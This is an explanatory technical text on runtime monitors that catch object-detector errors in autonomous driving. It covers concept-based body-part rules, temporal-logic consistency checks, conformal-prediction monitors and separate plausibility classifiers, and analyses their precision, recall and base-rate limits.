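Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial proportion of detection errors, and that it recovered most of EfficientDet D1's errors. One way to test this is to compare the monitor with one that raises an alarm on every image. An always-on alarm has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate b, so its F1 is 2b / (1 + b). At a base rate of 27.7%, its F1 is 0.43, its F10 is 0.975 and its F0.1 is 0.28.

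The best scores for Mask R-CNN were an F1 of 0.466 and an F10 of 0.975. If the 27.7% share of faulty images applies to this detector, the monitor's F10 was no better than that of a constant alarm and its F1 was only slightly better. An F1 of 0.466 could come, for instance, from a recall of 70% and a precision of 35%. In 1,000 images with 277 faulty ones, such a monitor would raise 194 correct alarms and 360 false ones, so it would flag about half of the correct images.

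Schwalbe and colleagues don't say which detector the 27.7% base rate belongs to, but their other results suggest Mask R-CNN. An alarm threshold of 0 flags every image, so the best F10 is at least that of a constant alarm. A constant alarm has an F10 of 0.975 only if the base rate is between 27.4% and 28.3%, a range that includes the stated figure.

The EfficientDet D1 results do not fit a base rate of 27.7%. At that rate, an F10 of 0.993 would require a monitor that catches nearly every faulty image and wrongly flags fewer than 30% of the others. Such a monitor would have an AUC above 0.70 even in the worst case, but the highest reported value is 0.696. If the 0.993 also comes from flagging every image, the base rate for EfficientDet D1 was between 57% and 60%. A higher rate is plausible because this detector is less accurate and its window covers a smaller part of the photograph.

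At such a base rate, an alarm that always fires would have an F1 between 0.72 and 0.75, and the monitor's best was 0.755. Of 1,000 images, 580 would be faulty. With 98% recall, the monitor would flag 568 of them, but with 60% precision it would also flag about 380 of the 420 correct images. It would leave only about 50 images unflagged, about 12 of them faulty. If the inferred base rate is right, the monitor caught most errors only by flagging nearly every image.

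The highest alarm scores are more informative. With the same assumed base rate, the stricter threshold for EfficientDet D1 would give 58 correct alarms and 3 false ones in 1,000 images. For Mask R-CNN, the best F0.1 of 0.492 is well above the 0.28 of a constant alarm. This score implies that no threshold that caught at least a tenth of the faulty images had a precision above about 51%. A strong breach is therefore good evidence of an error in EfficientDet D1 and moderate evidence in Mask R-CNN, but most errors in either detector cause no strong breach.

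Unlike a constant alarm, the monitor can show where an error is, but the image-level scores don't measure whether it points to the right place. If the detector misses a person on the left and the monitor mistakes a branch on the right for an arm, the image counts as a correct alarm. The pixel-level results do take location into account, but an AUC alone does not show how many missed persons received at least one alarm. An evaluation meant for a car would need to include that count.

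### The default threshold, fuzziness and calibration

Every version of the monitor did much worse with an alarm threshold of 0.5, the seemingly natural choice, than with its best threshold. For Mask R-CNN, all six F1 scores at 0.5 are below 0.43, the score for raising the alarm every time. The Boolean version's F1 of 0.146 implies a recall of only 8% to 10%, if its precision was at least the base rate.

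The recall is so low that too few scores must have reached 0.5, so the best thresholds were probably well below that. This is probably because the error definition counts the whole area of a missed person, while the monitor adds up only visible limbs. For example, a missed person whose torso and limbs fill the window makes the image faulty, but if an arm fills a quarter of that window with an alarm score of 0.8, the smoothed score is only 0.2.

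At the default threshold, switching from Boolean to Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic nearly doubled F1 for Mask R-CNN, from 0.146 to 0.282, and raised it from 0.421 to 0.557 for EfficientDet D1. This is probably because the Łukasiewicz "or" adds up weak signs from several masks. Product logic, which is also fuzzy, scored between Boolean and Łukasiewicz logic.

Most of this advantage disappears when each version uses its best threshold. Fuzzy logic raises the best F1 by about 0.01 at most, and the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02. The thresholds that gave the best F1 were also nearly the same across the logics, even though a single pixel can have very different scores in them. Fuzzy logic is therefore most useful when engineers have no data for tuning the threshold, or when the monitor has to work in conditions where the tuned threshold is no longer best.

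Schwalbe and colleagues' claim that fuzzy logic does substantially better on measures that favour precision, such as F0.1, holds for Mask R-CNN but not for EfficientDet D1. Fuzzy logic raises F0.1 from 0.421 to as much as 0.492 for Mask R-CNN. For EfficientDet D1, plain Boolean logic scores 0.899, and no fuzzy version exceeds it.

Calibrating the concept models had even less effect. It raised EfficientDet D1's AUC by 0.005 to 0.007 and left Mask R-CNN's practically unchanged, while the best F1 of Mask R-CNN's fuzzy versions fell by 0.001. In preliminary tests on single pixels, calibration raised recall but lowered precision, so F1 stayed about the same.

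Schwalbe and colleagues give no margins of error for these alarm results. With about 750 faulty and 1,950 correct images, the standard error of an AUC near 0.63 is about 0.012 by a standard formula, nearly as much as the whole gain from fuzzy logic for Mask R-CNN. The comparison between versions is more reliable than that standard error suggests, because all of them processed the same images. Still, gains of a few thousandths are too small to justify choosing one version over another without a test on the engineers' own data.

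### False detections and rare errors

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the person-has-parts rule on each reported person box separately. They counted a box as false if its score was above 0.5 and hand-drawn person boxes covered less than 20% of its area, so a box that is only shifted to one side usually counts as correct. By this definition, 1.60% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet D1's were false. All the versions in the table used calibrated concept models.

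| Detector and logic | AUC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | Best F1 | Best F0.1 | Best F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, Boolean | 0.929 | 0.123 | 0.230 | 0.145 | 0.854 |
| Mask R-CNN, Łukasiewicz | 0.927 | 0.136 | 0.251 | 0.172 | 0.844 |
| Mask R-CNN, product | 0.930 | 0.132 | 0.250 | 0.172 | 0.847 |
| EfficientDet D1, Boolean | 0.986 | 0.024 | 0.118 | 0.115 | 0.480 |
| EfficientDet D1, Łukasiewicz | 0.889 | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.464 |
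| EfficientDet D1, product | 0.985 | 0.028 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.452 |

Which score belongs to which detector is inferred from the base rates. At Mask R-CNN's base rate of 1.60%, a constant alarm has an F10 of 0.62, so a best F10 below 0.5 cannot belong to Mask R-CNN. At the other detector's base rate of 0.03%, a constant alarm has an F10 of only 0.03.

The AUC values are much higher than those for the body-part rule, but the F1 scores are much lower. This happens because F1 depends on precision, which falls as errors become rarer, while the AUC does not change. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 cases, it would perform as follows at the three base rates from the experiment:

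| Base rate | Errors | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.7% | 27,700 | 24,930 | 3,615 | 87% |
| 1.6% | 1,600 | 1,440 | 4,920 | 23% |
| 0.03% | 30 | 27 | about 5,000 | 0.5% |

To reach a precision of 50% at the lowest base rate, this monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.027%, or one false alarm for every 3,700 correct boxes. Even a validation set with thousands of correct boxes would be too small to set the alarm threshold reliably for that rate, because only one or two boxes would lie above the threshold.

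The person-has-parts rule clearly beats a constant alarm, with a best F1 of 0.25 against 0.03 for Mask R-CNN, but its alarms are still mostly wrong. The best F0.1 of 0.172 means that no threshold with a recall of at least 10% had a precision above about 17%. At least five out of six flagged boxes were real persons, so a car that ignored every flagged box would mostly be ignoring people.

Some of the high AUC may also come from the error definition. Only boxes with a detection score above 0.5 could count as false, and in the fuzzy versions a box's alarm score never exceeds its detection score. Detectors also produce many low-scoring boxes. If the test included these, they automatically counted as correct and received low alarm scores, which would raise the AUC whether or not the body-part masks worked. It is unclear from the published description whether the test included them. Including them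 would also explain why so few boxes from EfficientDet D1 were false, although a detector that misses many people and rarely reports one who isn't there would also have a low rate of false boxes.

The results for EfficientDet D1 may depend on very few cases. The photographs contain 10,777 labelled persons, so if the detector reported about one box per person, 0.03% would be about three false boxes. For this detector, fuzzy logic did better than Boolean logic at the default threshold and worse at the best threshold, but neither difference is reliable with so few errors. Schwalbe and colleagues add that the monitor worked poorly on very small boxes and much better on larger ones.

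### Comparing detectors and finding hard cases

The truth values can also be useful before a detector goes into a vehicle. Once the concept models exist, engineers can compute the values without labels, so they can evaluate a rule on as many images as they can process. They can average the values to compare detectors, or sort them to find images to inspect.

In the 2022 experiment, the average truth value of the body-part rule was closer to 1 for Mask R-CNN than for EfficientDet D1, with a shortfall at most half as large. Mask R-CNN was also the more accurate detector, but two detectors are too few to establish a connection between accuracy and consistency. The six video detectors in the ROAD-R study showed no such connection.

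An average truth value can also be high for bad reasons. If a detector's activations contain no information about limbs, its concept masks stay close to 0 and the rule holds everywhere. A detector that covers every image with one confident person box also gets a perfect score. Engineers comparing detectors should therefore report the quality of the concept masks and the rate of false detections alongside the average, and use the same image size for all of them.

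Finding hard cases requires less of the monitor. Schwalbe and colleagues ranked images by how badly they broke the body-part rule, leaving out pixels with an alarm score of 0.001 or less so that empty background did not outweigh the rest. They then inspected the worst images by hand. Besides the undersized boxes and the confusion with animals and puppets in Mask R-CNN, they found that EfficientDet D1 misses people whose faces are only slightly hidden by an object, the viewing angle or the edge of the picture. They suggest adding training images of similar situations, such as people who appear in separate parts behind an obstacle, but did not test whether this would reduce the errors.

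False alarms matter less in this use because each one takes a reviewer only a few seconds and doesn't cause a car to brake. If engineers have time to inspect only the highest-ranked images, the monitor needs good precision at low recall, where it did best. For EfficientDet D1, at least 95% of the images above the strict threshold were faulty, compared with perhaps 58% of a random selection.

Ferreira and colleagues report that companies commonly store large numbers of frames after deployment, label them later and retrain the network. A rule monitor could similarly help decide which of these frames to keep. Frames selected this way would be unsuitable for estimating how often the detector fails, because they over-represent errors that leave a limb visible and contain few errors that break no rule. For that estimate, engineers also need to label a random sample.

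Engineers could search for hard cases instead of waiting for them. In a short position paper, *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose looking for tiny changes to an image that make a network's outputs illogical. Existing attacks of this kind aim only to change the final answer, for example so that a network no longer recognises a stop sign.

### Evidence from newer detectors

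No replication of the 2022 experiment on newer detectors appears to have been published. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods*, repeats the claim that the monitor could uncover a substantial number of errors at runtime, but refers to the same experiment. The thesis proposal from the University of Lübeck, which describes the original setup as very small, outlines a replication that would compare convolutional networks with vision transformers, large detectors with small ones, and everyday photographs with road scenes. It would also use a more varied set of rules and measure false alarms against the errors uncovered.

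Zimmermann and colleagues report the closest newer result, using a different kind of monitor on what appear to be the same 2,693 photographs. They trained it on about 58,000 photographs labelled by whether YOLOv8, a more recent detector, had missed anyone. Its AUC was 0.929, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 for the body-part rule. The gap suggests that missed persons in such photographs are far more predictable than the 2022 results imply. It does not measure how much better one method is, because the detector and the definition of an error differ, and the learned monitor needs a second large network. In the Zimmermann study, three methods that only look for unusual activations had an AUC between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing.

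## Rules that span several video frames

The rule monitors described so far check each image separately, although the detector in a car processes continuous video. If a detector reports a pedestrian at 0.1 and 0.3 seconds but not at 0.2 seconds, it probably missed the pedestrian at 0.2 seconds, unless something briefly hid them. A monitor can find this error just by comparing the detector's current list of objects with earlier lists, without concept models or a visible limb.

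A gap between two sightings of the same object suggests a missed detection, while an object that appears for a single frame suggests a false detection. If an object changes class, at least one of the classes is wrong. If it jumps across the image, a box is badly placed or the software has confused two objects. Class changes can be dangerous even when the object is detected. Hekmatnejad and colleagues recount that in the Uber crash of 2018, several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not classify her consistently, so the car could not predict her path.

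A temporal rule can catch a missed object only if the detector reports that object in at least one frame. If the detector never reports the woman behind the truck, her absence is consistent from frame to frame and breaks no temporal rule.

### What a developer supplies

The model assertions of Kang and colleagues include a ready-made form for such rules, called a consistency assertion. A developer supplies three things:

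- an identifier function, which determines which outputs belong to the same object
- an attributes function, which lists the properties that should stay the same, such as the class
- a time threshold T, the shortest time for which an object may plausibly appear or disappear

The software gives each new box in a traffic video a number and keeps that number for as long as the box persists, because it usually has no licence plate to identify the vehicle by.

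The software generates the checks from these three inputs. One check compares the attributes of all outputs with the same identifier. Another, the flicker check, allows each object at most one change between "present" and "absent" within any window of T seconds. Suppose T is one second and the camera records ten frames a second. If a car is present in frames 1 to 3, absent in 4 and 5, and present again in frame 6, its two changes are 0.2 seconds apart and the check raises an alarm. A car that drives out of view changes only once, so it raises no alarm.

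Kang and colleagues tested assertions on four tasks: faces in television news, vehicles in a night-time street video, vehicles seen by a self-driving car's camera and laser scanner, and heart rhythms in electrocardiograms. The right time threshold depends on the task. For heart rhythms, they chose 30 seconds because European cardiology guidelines require at least that much signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation. For each assertion, they drew 50 alarms at random and checked by hand whether the model had made an error.

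| Assertion | What raises an alarm | Alarms with a model error |
|---|---|---|
| News | A face in one scene changes identity, gender or hair colour | 100% |
| Heart rhythm | The diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| Flicker | A vehicle disappears and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle is present too briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
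| Agree | The laser scanner's detector has a box where the camera's has none | 98% |

The last two assertions need only one frame. Each figure is based on 50 alarms, so a measured 96% is compatible with a true precision anywhere from about 86% to 99%. The news result may also be higher than it would be on typical footage, since the researchers who supplied the 50 hours of video already knew it to be problematic. The team examined only flagged cases, so the table doesn't show recall, and it is unclear how many of the detector's misses left a gap.

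To test whether the assertions catch confident mistakes, the team looked at the ten highest-confidence errors that each assertion found in the street video. Some had higher confidence than about 94% of all boxes. A missing box has no confidence score, so for flicker they averaged the scores of the boxes around the gap. A high-confidence flicker error is therefore one where the detector gave the vehicle high scores just before and after missing it.

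### One sentence as a formula

Consistency assertions cover a few common patterns. For more specific rules, engineers can use a temporal logic designed for perception. Older temporal logics describe a fixed set of signals, such as speed and steering angle, but the number of objects in a video changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which Dokhanchi and colleagues used in 2018, therefore has variables that range over the objects in a frame. A formula can also store the time at which it selects an object and refer to that time in a later part. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, also lets formulas refer to the areas of bounding boxes and their overlaps.

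Take the sentence "a pedestrian seen with high confidence stays detected for the next two frames, unless they are leaving the image". In the notation of these logics, slightly simplified, it becomes

□ ∀a@x: (Pedestrian(a) ∧ P(a) > 0.8 ∧ Inside(a)) → □ (F − x ≤ 2 → ∃b: b = a)

The sign □ means "in this frame and all later ones". ∀a@x means "for every object a in the frame, with the frame's number stored as x". P(a) is the object's confidence score. F is the number of the frame under examination, so F − x is the number of frames since the sighting. The last part, ∃b: b = a, requires an object with the same identity in frame F. Inside(a) means that the object's box is at least 50 pixels from the left and right edges of the image.

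Suppose a detector processes five video frames, each 1,000 pixels wide. The table gives the score and horizontal extent of each pedestrian's box.

| Frame | Pedestrian 7 | Pedestrian 9 | Result for pedestrian 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91, pixels 400–460 | 0.90, pixels 915–960 | Breach: absent in frame 3 |
| 2 | 0.88, pixels 410–470 | 0.87, pixels 945–990 | Breach: absent in frame 3 |
| 3 | No box | No box | Nothing to check |
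| 4 | 0.84, pixels 430–490 | No box | Holds so far |
| 5 | 0.62, pixels 440–500 | No box | Condition not met |

Pedestrian 9 also disappears in frame 3 but causes no breach, because its box was already within 50 pixels of the edge in frame 1. The margin has to be at least as wide as the distance a pedestrian can cover in the image within two frames. If pedestrian 9 had started at pixel 900, with its box's right edge at 945, the rule would have applied and the ordinary exit would have caused a false alarm.

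The output for pedestrian 7 breaks the rule twice, although the detector missed the pedestrian only once. A monitor should therefore group breaches that refer to the same gap before it counts them. The formula would give the same result if pedestrian 7 had walked behind a lamp post in frame 3. Engineers can exclude some of these cases with a spatial condition, such as requiring that no other box covers the place where the pedestrian should be. This works only if the detector has a class for the object in front, and most detectors have none for lamp posts.

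Even a short formula can contain a mistake that is hard to notice. To detect jumps between frames, *PerceMon*, the runtime tool of Balakrishnan and colleagues, checks that an object's box shares at least 30% of its area with the same object's box in the previous frame. As printed, the formula requires the previous frame to contain an object b for which "if b is the same object, the boxes overlap" is true. Any other object satisfies this because the "if" part is false, so the rule can never fail when the previous frame contains two or more objects. Replacing "if … then" with "and" would correct it. As with rules for single images, engineers should test a formula on examples that ought to break it.

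### What the checks cost to compute

To test *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan and colleagues connected it to a driving simulator, a YOLO object detector and a program that tracks the detector's boxes. They simulated a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset and a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly crossing. They monitored the rule against jumps and a rule for consistent detections. Under the second rule, if an object away from the image margins has a score above 0.8, the same object must have had a score above 0.7 in the previous frame.

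| Average number of objects | Consistent detections | Rule against jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms per frame | 0.007 ms per frame |
| 5 | 0.014 ms per frame | 0.023 ms per frame |
| 10 | 0.54 ms per frame | 0.63 ms per frame |

At ten frames a second, the computer has 100 milliseconds for each frame, so even the slowest check used less than 1% of that time. However, doubling the objects from five to ten increased the time by a factor of 27 to 39, and three measurements are too few to predict the computing time for a crowded street. The team reported only compute times, not how many of the breaches were real errors. Some would not have been errors. For example, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and first appears in the middle of the image, a confident and correct first detection breaks the consistency rule.

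The time needed to check a formula grows fastest with the number of objects it compares. In a scene with 10 objects, a formula with one object variable has 10 cases to check in each frame, one with two variables has 100, and one with four has 10,000. References to stored moments can also take a lot of time to check. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that checking arbitrary formulas in their logic is PSPACE-hard, so no known method keeps the running time manageable in every case as formulas grow.

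They also identify a large group of formulas that a program can check in polynomial time. In these formulas, once a new moment is stored, the part that depends on it must not refer back to variables from outside. The pedestrian rule above belongs to this group because it stores only one moment. Their rule that an object leaving on the right may only reappear from the right within the next second falls outside the group, because it stores two moments and compares objects across them. Spatial operations add computation, and the amount depends on how the program represents shapes. In tests on recordings, their tool handled many complex rules in a practical amount of time.

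### Mistaken identities

All of these rules depend on recognising the same object in successive frames. A detector doesn't do this, so a separate program, the tracker, matches new boxes to old ones and gives each object an identity number. A wrong match can create a false breach or hide a real one.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues use six frames from the street dataset KITTI as their running example. They assigned the identity numbers by hand and note that some objects are not tracked correctly. In the first frame, pedestrian 3 is at pixels 522 to 632 and pedestrian 4 is at pixels 861 to 954. In the second frame, 0.04 seconds later, the only pedestrian is at pixels 877 to 972 and has the number 3. Judging by the position, this is the person previously numbered 4. A rule that every object must persist would report number 4 as missing, although the detector still has a box there. It would not report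 that the box at 522 has disappeared, because another person now has the number 3.

This mix-up would violate the rule against jumps, since number 3 moves about 350 pixels in one frame. But the alarm would indicate a tracking error, and the detector might be working correctly. The same recording also has a real inconsistency, because the detector labels a cyclist as a pedestrian in the third frame, in almost the same place.

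Kang and colleagues found that the detector's output was right and the identifier was wrong in 12% of the "appear" alarms and 4% of the "flicker" alarms they examined. Their scene was a fixed view of a street, and the share would probably be higher in a crowd filmed from a moving car, where people cross in front of each other.

Engineers can avoid identity numbers by treating two boxes as the same object if they overlap and have the same class. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest this as a more conservative substitute if the frame rate is high enough. This method makes formulas more complicated because the monitor must store each earlier box. It also cannot detect a change of class, since two boxes with different classes don't count as the same object.

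When the detector misses an object for a few frames, some trackers fill the gap by predicting the object's position. This helps the software that plans the car's path, but it hides the missed detections from a monitor that reads the tracker's output. To check the detector, the monitor has to take only the identity numbers from the tracker and look for the boxes in the detector's own list.

### The price of waiting

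The flicker check raises its alarm when the object returns. By then, the detector has found the pedestrian again and the warning is no longer useful to the planning software. If the gap lasts 0.8 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 11 metres before the alarm. The pedestrian formula is faster, because it fails in the first frame without a box. However, it also fails whenever someone walks behind an obstacle, whereas the flicker check raises no alarm for people who stay hidden for longer than T.

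A monitor can wait to raise an alarm until a pedestrian has been missing from the detector's output for several frames in a row. At ten frames a second, three frames take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4.2 metres. If a detector missed a visible person in 10% of frames at random, it would miss three in a row only once in a thousand times, so the wait would filter out almost all harmless flicker. Long gaps, which are the dangerous ones, are more common than this calculation implies, because a person whom a bag or a strange pose makes hard to recognise is usually just as hard to recognise a tenth of a second later.

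Engineers can apply the same idea to rules for single images, for instance by raising an alarm only if the body-part rule fails near the same place in three successive frames. This should filter out brief noise in the concept masks, though waiting again uses up 4.2 metres. It will not filter out a mannequin's arm, which appears in every frame. The 2022 experiment used separate photographs, so it provides no evidence of how much waiting would help.

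If a rule refers to future frames, the monitor can confirm it only after those frames arrive. A rule about the next two frames, for example, delays confirmation by two frames, while rules that refer only to the past cause no delay. *PerceMon* keeps recent frames in a buffer whose length depends on how far the formula reaches into the past and the future.

Rules that span several frames are harder to apply at a low frame rate. Kang and colleagues did not use the flicker check on their self-driving dataset because it had only two frames a second. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car moves about 7 metres between such frames, and an object can enter and leave the view in that time.

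Delay does not matter when engineers use the gaps to improve the detector later. If a vehicle is missing from one frame, a program can insert a box at the average of its positions in neighbouring frames. Kang and colleagues retrained their street-video detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had set off the flicker check. They used corrections of this kind instead of human labels, and the detector's mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9. Correcting labels in ROAD-R gained much less, because neighbouring frames often show what the right label is, while rules about a single frame do not.

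### Rules about the driving

The rule "a detected pedestrian stays detected" applies to the perception system's output, while "the car keeps two metres away from pedestrians" applies to the behaviour of the whole system. A car can obey the second rule even if its detector misses someone on the far pavement, and it can break the rule with a perfect detector if the planning software is at fault. If a monitor measures the distance using the detector's own list of pedestrians, the rule can appear to hold while the car drives towards someone the detector missed.

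Two studies from 2026 evaluate behavioural rules directly from images, without using the detector's list. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate seven quantities, including the free space ahead, from small overhead images. Each quantity is positive when a safety condition holds. The score for "the way ahead has been clear for the last 16 steps" is then the lowest free-space value over that period, and the score for "it was clear at least once" is the highest.

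One study compared two monitor designs. The rolling monitor estimates the current values of seven quantities and stores the earlier ones. The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates the lowest and highest value of each quantity over each of five periods, for a total of 70 numbers. Engineers can combine these numbers with "and" and "or" into new rules without retraining the network.

Both monitors subtract a safety margin, set by conformal prediction, from their estimates. The team ran the network on 1,000 simulated episodes with known answers, recorded how much it overestimated safety in each, and sorted these errors. The 901st smallest error is the margin. If new episodes come from the same conditions, the corrected estimate has at most a 10% chance of being too optimistic. The monitor certifies a moment as safe only if the corrected estimate is positive.

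This guarantee has two versions, one for a single random moment in an episode and a stricter one for all moments together. The way ahead had almost always been clear for the last 16 steps, and the table shows how often each monitor could certify this.

| Test data and guarantee | Rolling | Semantic basis |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated crossroad, random moment | 60.0% | 87.4% |
| Simulated crossroad, whole episode | 36.2% | 36.5% |
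| Waymo driving data, random moment | 74.4% | 85.5% |
| Waymo driving data, whole episode | 65.5% | 40.7% |

Under the guarantee for a random moment, the semantic-basis monitor did better because it makes one estimate for the whole period, while the rolling monitor has to allow for the worst error in 17 separate estimates. The stricter guarantee, which is more relevant for a car, removed this advantage. It is still modest. The Waymo episodes last 8.8 seconds, so if one in ten may contain an estimate that is too optimistic, there could be about 40 such episodes in an hour of driving. Most of these estimates would not hide a danger, and in the tests no certificate under the stricter guarantee was wrong. However, the test images were simple bird's-eye drawings of recorded traffic, which are much easier to interpret than a camera's view of a street.

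*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a predicate with reference images that an engineer supplies, such as pictures of a robot gripper that holds nothing. A pretrained network converts these and the current image into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for similar scenes. The predicate is true if the distance from the current embedding to the nearest reference embedding is below a threshold. In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.409 and the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The rule "the gripper always holds nothing" fails in the fourth frame, when the robot grasps an object.

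They also use conformal prediction, but to limit missed events. For each calibration recording, they find the frame that truly shows the concept but lies furthest from the references. They then set the threshold high enough to cover that frame in about 90% of recordings. In a simulated navigation task, this raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. As with the other study, the guarantee no longer holds when conditions differ from those in the calibration recordings.

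On five recordings of real robot arms, the method reached an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024. It identified the order of the steps correctly in four of the five recordings. In the fifth, the steps looked so alike that their embeddings overlapped. This difficulty would arise constantly on a street, because a distant pedestrian changes only a few pixels of an image. Neither study compared its predicates with a detector's list of objects, so it is unknown how many missed pedestrians such monitors would find.

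## Errors that break no rule, and checks by separate models

When a rule monitor raises no alarm, the detector may be right, or it may have made an error that the monitor missed, and the two cases look the same on the road.

### Four outcomes in the street scene

The body-part rule can hold or fail, and the detector can be right or wrong about the people in view. The street scene has an example of each combination:

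| | The detector is right | The detector is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach** | A mannequin in a shop window has a visible arm, and the detector reports no person there: a false alarm | The detector misses the woman behind the truck, and the arm mask has a value of 0.9 on her forearm: a correct alarm |
| **No breach** | The detector reports a man on the pavement, and his limbs lie inside his box: no alarm, and none needed | The detector misses the woman, and all five body-part masks are close to 0 on her: an error without an alarm |

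The mannequin may make the car slow down unnecessarily, but the last case is far more dangerous. Suppose the highest body-part value anywhere on the woman is 0.05. No person box covers her, so the alarm score is also 0.05, no higher than on a patch of asphalt with a little noise in the arm mask.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes the same weakness in consistency tests generally. Each of its tests checks for a certain set of faults and either passes or fails. A test may pass despite the faults if they are consistent with each other, for example if two classifiers fail in the same way. Under the body-part rule, the faults are consistent when the detector misses both a person and that person's limbs.

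### Why the detector and the concept models fail together

A concept model computes a weighted sum of the detector's activations, so it cannot recover information that earlier layers have lost. On a dark street, the woman's sleeve may hardly differ from the truck behind it. Motion blur can smear a forearm that is only a few pixels wide. In both cases, the layers that should respond to an arm respond weakly, which affects both the person score and the arm mask. Schwalbe and colleagues list insufficient representations in the network among the causes of faulty concept masks.

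An unfamiliar appearance can have the same effect even in good light. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes. Thick sleeves and long coats could weaken both the detector's response to the person and the concept models' response to the limbs. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that detecting faces instead of whole bodies might work better, because faces change less with the season. A monitor could add faces to its list of body parts, though that would not help with people facing away.

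A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose a car passes 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them in the dark:

| | Daylight | Dark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed by the detector | 18 (2%) | 50 (50%) | 68 |
| Pedestrians on whom the concept models find no limb | 45 (5%) | 80 (80%) | 125 |
| Missed pedestrians who cause an alarm | 17 | 10 | 27 |

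The concept models find a limb on 87.5% of all pedestrians. At that rate, the monitor would raise about 60 alarms for the 68 missed pedestrians, but it raises only 27. The table assumes that the detector and the concept models fail independently within each lighting condition. In practice, the people the detector misses in the dark probably have the weakest activations, so the true number of alarms would be even lower. Engineers therefore have to measure the concept masks on people the detector missed to find out how often the rule exposes a missed person. The overlap scores from the 2022 experiment can't show this because they cover all labelled body parts, many of which belong to people the detector found.

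The problem may grow as detectors improve. Schwalbe and colleagues report that their monitor in that experiment recovered a smaller share of errors for Mask R-CNN, the stronger detector, than for EfficientDet D1. The AUC, which does not depend on how common errors are, was also lower for Mask R-CNN. This may be because a strong detector misses people mainly when its activations contain hardly any trace of them, leaving nothing for a concept model to find. But the experiment compared only two detectors, at different image sizes, so this remains a conjecture.

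*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023), which is mainly about object detectors, treats stable concept representations as a condition for using concepts to find errors. It measures stability by combining how consistent the representations of one concept are with how clearly they differ from those of other concepts. Representations became more stable when the researchers aggregated the data into fewer dimensions.

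*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests how 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and bad weather, affect the concepts that are active when a model classifies small images. The score is the number of concepts active in both the clean and corrupted versions, divided by the number active in either. If "wheel", "window" and "door" are active in the clean image and "wheel", "door" and "fur" in the corrupted one, the score is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The paper's own model scored about 0.3 higher than the baseline on average and classified more accurately under 13 of the 15 corruptions, as one would expect if the same damage affects both concepts and classification. The test did not involve detectors or missed objects.

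### Errors outside every rule

Some errors break no rule even when the concept masks are perfect. If only the back of a man's head is visible above a low wall, none of the five listed parts is in view, and the detector can miss him without breaking the body-part rule. If the detector reports an ambulance as an ordinary van, the box still contains wheels, touches the ground and belongs to a vehicle, so the usual rules hold even though the car should give way to the ambulance.

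Other errors involve objects the detector has no class for. Ferreira and colleagues describe a network that labels street scenes but has no category for dogs, so it cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road. A rule that connects parts with objects cannot help much, because every dog's leg would break it whether or not the network was working normally. Images deliberately manipulated to fool a detector may also remain consistent with its rules.

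More parts and rules would cover some of these cases but would not solve the problem of shared activations. To address that, the monitor needs information from a source other than the detector.

### A separate classifier for every box

A separately trained second network can disagree with the detector even when the detector's activations and outputs are consistent with each other. Ferreira and colleagues say that the models in such a group should be good, independent and numerous enough. They also point out that an independent monitor, which never examines the detector, has difficulty predicting which images that detector will get wrong.

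Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (2023), built a separate check whose reasoning people can still read. It needs only the camera image and the detector's boxes, and it handles each box in four steps:

1. A program cuts the box out of the image and scales the crop to a standard size.
2. A filter turns the crop into a single-channel edge image that depends as little as possible on colour and lighting.
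3. A small network predicts which parts the crop contains, and then uses only these predictions to choose a class.
4. The program compares this class with the detector's class and raises an alarm if they differ.

The network in the third step is a concept bottleneck model. Its first half is a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, which outputs a score for each of five human parts (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five car parts (wheel, window, headlight, door and license plate). The second half has three layers and takes only these scores as input. The team trained both halves together on Broden, an image collection with labels for object parts, and penalised errors in both the part scores and the predicted class.

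For the coat outside the shop, the first half might give 0.6 for "torso" and less than 0.2 for head, arm, leg and hand. The second half would then probably reject the class "person", and an engineer could see why from the part scores. This check does roughly the same job as the person-has-parts rule, but it uses a trained classifier instead of a written formula, and its part scores don't come from the detector's activations.

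The filter comes from a physical theory of how materials reflect light. It detects edges and has one adjustable number, the width of the blur it applies first. A wider blur suppresses more noise but removes more detail, and training sets the width to balance the two. Keser and colleagues say that the filter by design excludes biases based on colour, such as skin colour.

### Accuracy in bad images

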